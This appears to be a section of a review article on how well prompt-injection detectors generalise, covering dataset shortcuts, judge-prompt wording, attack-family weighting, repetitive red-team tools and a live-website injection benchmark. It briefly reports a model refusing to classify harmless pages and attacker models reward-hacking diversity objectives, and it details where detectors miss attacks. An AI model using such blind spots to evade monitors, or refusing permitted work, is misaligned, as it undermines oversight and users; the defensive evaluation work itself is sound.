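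Ordinary cross-validation randomly divides the prompts into, say, five parts, trains the detector on four and tests it on the fifth, then repeats until each part has been the test set. Because the division is random, every dataset contributes to both training and testing. A leave-one-dataset-out test instead trains the detector on all the datasets except one and tests it on that one.

Fomin's detector was a linear classifier on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, which means it ranked an attack below a harmless prompt in 0.4% of pairs in the first test and 8.8% in the second. Across four models, Fomin reports that AUROC was 0.080 to 0.165 lower in the leave-one-dataset-out test than in cross-validation.

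The effect varied a great deal between datasets. Six of them have official test sets, which makes it possible to compare accuracy when the detector had trained on the same source with accuracy when it had not:

| Dataset | Source in training | Source left out |
|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
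| Deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron, a set of business emails, contains no attacks, so every error on it is a false positive. The false positive rate on Enron rose from 0.8% to 17.4% when the detector hadn't trained on those emails. On Dolly, a set of general questions and instructions, the rate was only 0.4% even when Dolly was left out of training.

Results on one model did not predict results on another. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the detector caught 98.9% of that dataset's injections using Llama-3.1-8B and none using Qwen-3.5-2B.

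The AUROC of 0.912 may overstate the gap. Each left-out dataset has its own classifier, and this AUROC comes from ranking all their scores in one list. If some classifiers generally give higher scores than others, the combined AUROC will understate how well they perform individually. But accuracy, which doesn't depend on that ranking, also fell on most of the datasets.

It is also unclear how much of the gap comes from shortcuts. Fomin identified 14 internal features that behaved like dataset shortcuts, but removing them changed the average AUROC by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that they cause the gap. Part of the gap may come from attacks unlike anything in the training data. None of seven standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more weight, improved the results by more than 0.7 points.

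Even leaving out one dataset can be too lenient a test, because a similar dataset may remain in training. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests. Accuracy on the two was 71.1% when Fomin left out one at a time and 44.6% when the whole category was left out of training.

Comparisons between detectors also depend on the false positive rate. Fomin reports that the probe beats Meta's Prompt Guard 2 on indirect injection at matched false positive rates, but the appendix shows the opposite. When both flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts, Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections and the probe caught 20.5%. The probe did beat Llama Guard when both flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts, catching 60.4% of indirect injections compared with Llama Guard's 27.4%.

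### One judge, four wordings

A general-purpose model used as a guard, like the one in Biswas's test, needs no training on attacks. This avoids learned dataset shortcuts, but the result then depends on the wording of the question. Fomin gave Llama-3.1-8B four versions of the question and tested each on the same 10,054 prompts, which were indirect injections and harmless text. The last column adds the precision each version would have if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack:

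| Wording | Detection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 11.0% | 1.4% | 0.8% |
| Mentions indirect injection | 23.5% | 0.5% | 4.5% |
| Includes three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Tells the model it is a security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% | 0.5% |

The security analyst wording detected more than eight times as many attacks as the plain question, but its alerts were the least reliable among the four wordings. It flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails from BIPIA, an indirect-injection benchmark, slightly below its detection rate on attacks. It seems to have made the model more likely to flag any email, with little improvement in its ability to tell attacks from ordinary email.

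Naming the threat was the only change that both raised detection and reduced false alarms, but that version still missed three quarters of the attacks. Fomin also tried asking the model to reason before answering, but on the adversarial inputs the model reached its output limit before giving a verdict.

A published result for a model used as a judge therefore applies only to the prompt tested. If that prompt was the best of several wordings, like the best of Dong and colleagues' 96 questions, it needs another test on data that wasn't used to choose it.

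### Three kinds of unfamiliar data

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset. They then tested the detectors on three combinations of data that they had kept out of training:

- harmful requests from HarmBench with everyday instructions from a set called Alpaca
- injections with NotInject, a set of look-alike harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks
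- Qualifire, a larger benchmark of ordinary injections and harmless prompts

The table gives detection rates at a false positive rate of 5%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are small language models that Akinrele and Gowda trained as classifiers. LLM Guard is an off-the-shelf scanner that they tested without training it, so the first column is not familiar data for it in the way it is for RoBERTa and DeBERTa.

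| Detector | Familiar data | HarmBench and Alpaca | Look-alikes | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| Sentence embeddings | 71.4% | 41.5% | 9.6% | 23.6% |
| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| LLM Guard | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

RoBERTa caught almost every attack on familiar data but less than a third on Qualifire. The best of these five detectors also changes from column to column. LLM Guard came first on Qualifire, but it caught only one of the 339 attacks in the look-alike test, and none at a false positive rate of 1%. It evidently scored many harmless prompts with suspicious words higher than nearly all the real injections.

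DeBERTa's 60.0% on the look-alikes is an average over three training runs, each on a different sample of the same data. The standard deviation was 37 points, so at least one run must have produced a detector that caught fewer than 40% of the attacks. A developer who trained the detector only once could have published a much higher or lower figure.

The rates for unfamiliar data may still be too high because Akinrele and Gowda, like Liu, set the thresholds on the test data. The best threshold can vary widely between datasets, and in Fomin's tests it ranged from 0.01 to 0.73.

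### How the mix of attacks sets the pooled rate

Detection rates also change when the proportions of familiar kinds of attack change. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, describes an open-source scanner called prompt-shield that combines several detectors. A July revision of the paper tests it on 50 business documents that had played no part in its design. The documents came from templates, and 30 of them contained a planted instruction. The scanner caught 22 of the 30, or 73%, but the results varied sharply by attack family:

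| Attack family | Recall |
|---|---|
| Stealing data | 1.000 |
| Giving the model a new role | 1.000 |
| Misusing tools | 1.000 |
| Overriding instructions | 0.500 |
| Extracting the system prompt | 0.167 |

The pooled recall, like the overall AUROCs in Gupta and Tembey's comparison, is an average weighted by each group's share of the attacks. The scanner's recall is 1.000 for data theft and 0.167 for system-prompt extraction. If a test set contained only these two types, the scanner would catch 92% of attacks when 90% were data theft, but 25% when 90% were system-prompt extraction.

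The recall for each attack family is uncertain because the families are small. The published figures are consistent with six attacks per family, of which the scanner caught six, six, six, three and one. True recall could be as high as 64% for the family where it caught one attack, and as low as 54% for those where it caught all six. The published scores also imply two false alarms among the 20 harmless documents, a false positive rate of 10%.

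Munirathinam found the same pattern on a larger scale with a simpler version of the scanner that used only handwritten text patterns. It caught 64.0%, 55.2% and 85.2% of attacks on three outside benchmarks. Across all three, it caught about 99% of attempts to steal data and 92% of explicit commands to override instructions, but only about 37% of subtler indirect injections. The combined rate over all 8,276 attacks was 63.0%, and 72% of those attacks came from the benchmark with the lowest rate. Weighting the benchmarks equally would raise the combined rate to 68%.

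An operator can recalculate the pooled rate for the mix of attacks they expect, but only if the paper reports a rate for each attack family. Weighting the families by harm may be more useful than weighting them by frequency.

### Why thousands of attacks may contain only a few ideas

A large collection of injections can still have little variety. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, studied automated tools that, like OpenAI's GPT-Red, generate injections for developers to train their agents against. Zorz (2026) reported on the research that November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*.

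He and colleagues ran two existing tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, on 560 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's task. Against the model Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded at least once on 68.75% of the pairs and collected 7,132 working injections. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies on 40 new pairs with three attacks that neither had trained on. They reported the highest success rate among the three attacks for each copy, which was 47.5% for the copy trained on PISmith's injections and 27.5% for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

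They repeated the comparison with another model and another training method. As numbers of hijacked tasks out of 40, the results were:

| Model | Training method | RL-Hammer's collection | PISmith's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B | Supervised | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Supervised | 6 | 8 |

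PISmith's collection gave the worse result in three of the four comparisons, but three of the differences are only one or two tasks. On Llama, the two collections were nearly the same size (1,671 and 1,783 injections), so those rows provide little evidence about the effect of a larger collection. On Qwen, one collection was much larger, and it gave the better result in one row and the worse result in the other. Zorz adds that the 40 pairs were known weak spots, since simple attacks had already worked on them. These results show that a bigger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but not that it usually makes the defence worse.

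The evidence of repetition is more direct. He et al. used a language model to describe the technique behind each successful injection, then measured how well the techniques found so far could explain a separate set of attacks. On a scale from 0 to 1, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stopped improving after the early stages. A tool they built to find new techniques reached about 0.60. Another language model assigned these scores, so their exact values matter less than the fact that RL-Hammer's and PISmith's scores stopped rising while both tools kept collecting attacks.

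Both tools were supposed to produce varied attacks, but they measured variety by differences in the text. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), the paper that introduced RL-Hammer, acknowledges that attacker models tend to "reward-hack" such objectives. According to He and colleagues, changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text was enough to satisfy these objectives.

Counting rewordings of the same attack as separate tests makes a detection rate look more certain than it is, as counting repeated runs of one test case does. Suppose a test has 100 rewordings of each of 10 techniques, and a detector catches every version of nine techniques and no version of the tenth. Its detection rate over the 1,000 attacks is 90%. If the attacks were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 2 percentage points either way. But the test has only ten independent results, so the 95% confidence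 interval for the detection rate on new techniques runs from about 55% to nearly 100%.

Rewordings usually don't all succeed or fail together. If there are n attacks with m rewordings of each technique, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same technique, then

effective number of attacks = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0.5, the 1,000 attacks provide about as much information as 20 independent ones. Rewordings also make ordinary cross-validation too easy, because a random split puts versions of the same attack in both the training and test data.

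### Injections collected from real websites

*BrowseSafe++* deals with several of these problems. For this paper, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied first-token confidence, built 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a detector can't separate them by topic or layout. In 32,187 of the pairs, the injection comes from a live website that a browser agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026.

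Agents read web pages in different forms, so the benchmark provides each page as HTML, as lightly formatted text called Markdown, as a screenshot and as an accessibility tree, the outline that browsers give to screen readers. Chen and colleagues tested 16 models on 18,350 pages, half of them harmless. The detection rates below follow from the published accuracies and false positive rates:

| Detector | Detection rate, HTML | False positives, HTML | False positives, Markdown | False positives, accessibility tree |
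|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% | 7.4% | 5.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 80% | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14.3% | 15.1% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21.0% | 21.2% | 19.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98% | 66.9% | 68.7% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% | 6.5% | 4.7% |

GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 both caught about 98% of attacks, but Haiku flagged two thirds of the harmless pages. If one page in 1,000 contained an injection, about 0.7% of the HTML pages GPT-6 Astra flagged would contain one.

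BrowseSafe-Guard is a small detector that Chen and colleagues trained on 29,500 of the pairs. Under the same assumption, its precision would be about 7%, the best in the table. But its test pages came from the same collection as its training pages, while the other models received only a written prompt. Its results are therefore closer to Fomin's cross-validation than to a leave-one-dataset-out test.

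How refusals are counted can change the false positive rate considerably. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 18% of the harmless HTML pages and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the rest. If a refusal counts as a flag, as it might for an agent that stops whenever its detector gives no answer, the false positive rate rises to 23.6%.

The page's format affected which attacks the models caught. In Markdown, detection fell by 14 to 16 points for three types of attack, including attempts to give the model a new role, but by only about 4 points for explicit commands to ignore earlier instructions. Some models had more trouble with screenshots, such as GPT-5.4 nano, whose F1 was 78 on the accessibility tree and 38 on screenshots.

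Checking several forms of the same page catches more attacks but also raises more false alarms. The open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B caught 73.7% of attacks in its best single form and 87.7% when a flag on any of the three text forms counted. Its false positive rate on one of those forms, the accessibility tree, was 35%, so the combined rate must be at least that high.

The benchmark covers more than 70 languages and 12 kinds of website, but the pooled rates mostly reflect English text on common kinds of page. Of the 9,175 injections in the test set, 8,350 include English and 17 include Japanese. Missing every Japanese injection would lower a detector's overall detection rate by less than 0.2 percentage points. Checkout pages, where an agent might spend the user's money, account for only 46 of the pairs, so missing every injection on them would lower the rate by half a point.

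The way Chen and colleagues found the injections probably makes the detection rates somewhat too high. A page from a live website entered the collection only if a classifier or one of 25 text patterns flagged it and at least four of six votes by three language models then confirmed an injection. The collection therefore lacks attacks that all these systems tend to miss. GPT-5.5 cast two of the six votes, which may inflate its own result in particular.

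The same process gives a rare indication of precision on real traffic. The classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. After duplicates were removed, the votes confirmed 58,036 of the pages flagged by the classifier or the text patterns. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, at most about 11% of its distinct flagged pages would have contained a confirmed injection.

Real attacks also changed during 2026. Chen and colleagues had seen 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and another 133 appeared by late September 2026. Each injection from a live website has a date, so a developer can train a detector on the earlier ones and test it on the later ones. This matches conditions after release more closely than a random split does.

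### What fixed tests are still good for

Good results on a fixed set of attacks, however varied or unfamiliar, do not carry over to adaptive attackers.

Fixed tests remain useful for comparing detectors because every detector is tested on the same inputs. Suppose the old version of a detector catches 900 of 1,000 attacks and the new version catches 880. If each had been tested on its own random sample of attacks, the difference could easily be due to chance. On a shared set, the comparison can focus on the attacks that only one version catches. Suppose the old version alone catches 30 and the new version alone catches 10. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would arise by chance about once in 500 times, so the new version is very probably worse on attacks of this kind.

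A fixed test can also reveal a regression that better results elsewhere would hide. Akinrele and Gowda added a handwritten list of suspicious phrases to their word-frequency detector. At a 5% false positive rate, the list raised detection from 62.5% to 63.7% on familiar data but cut it from 54.5% to 4.7% on the test with look-alike harmless prompts. A developer who ran both tests before each release would catch the drop without simulating an attacker.
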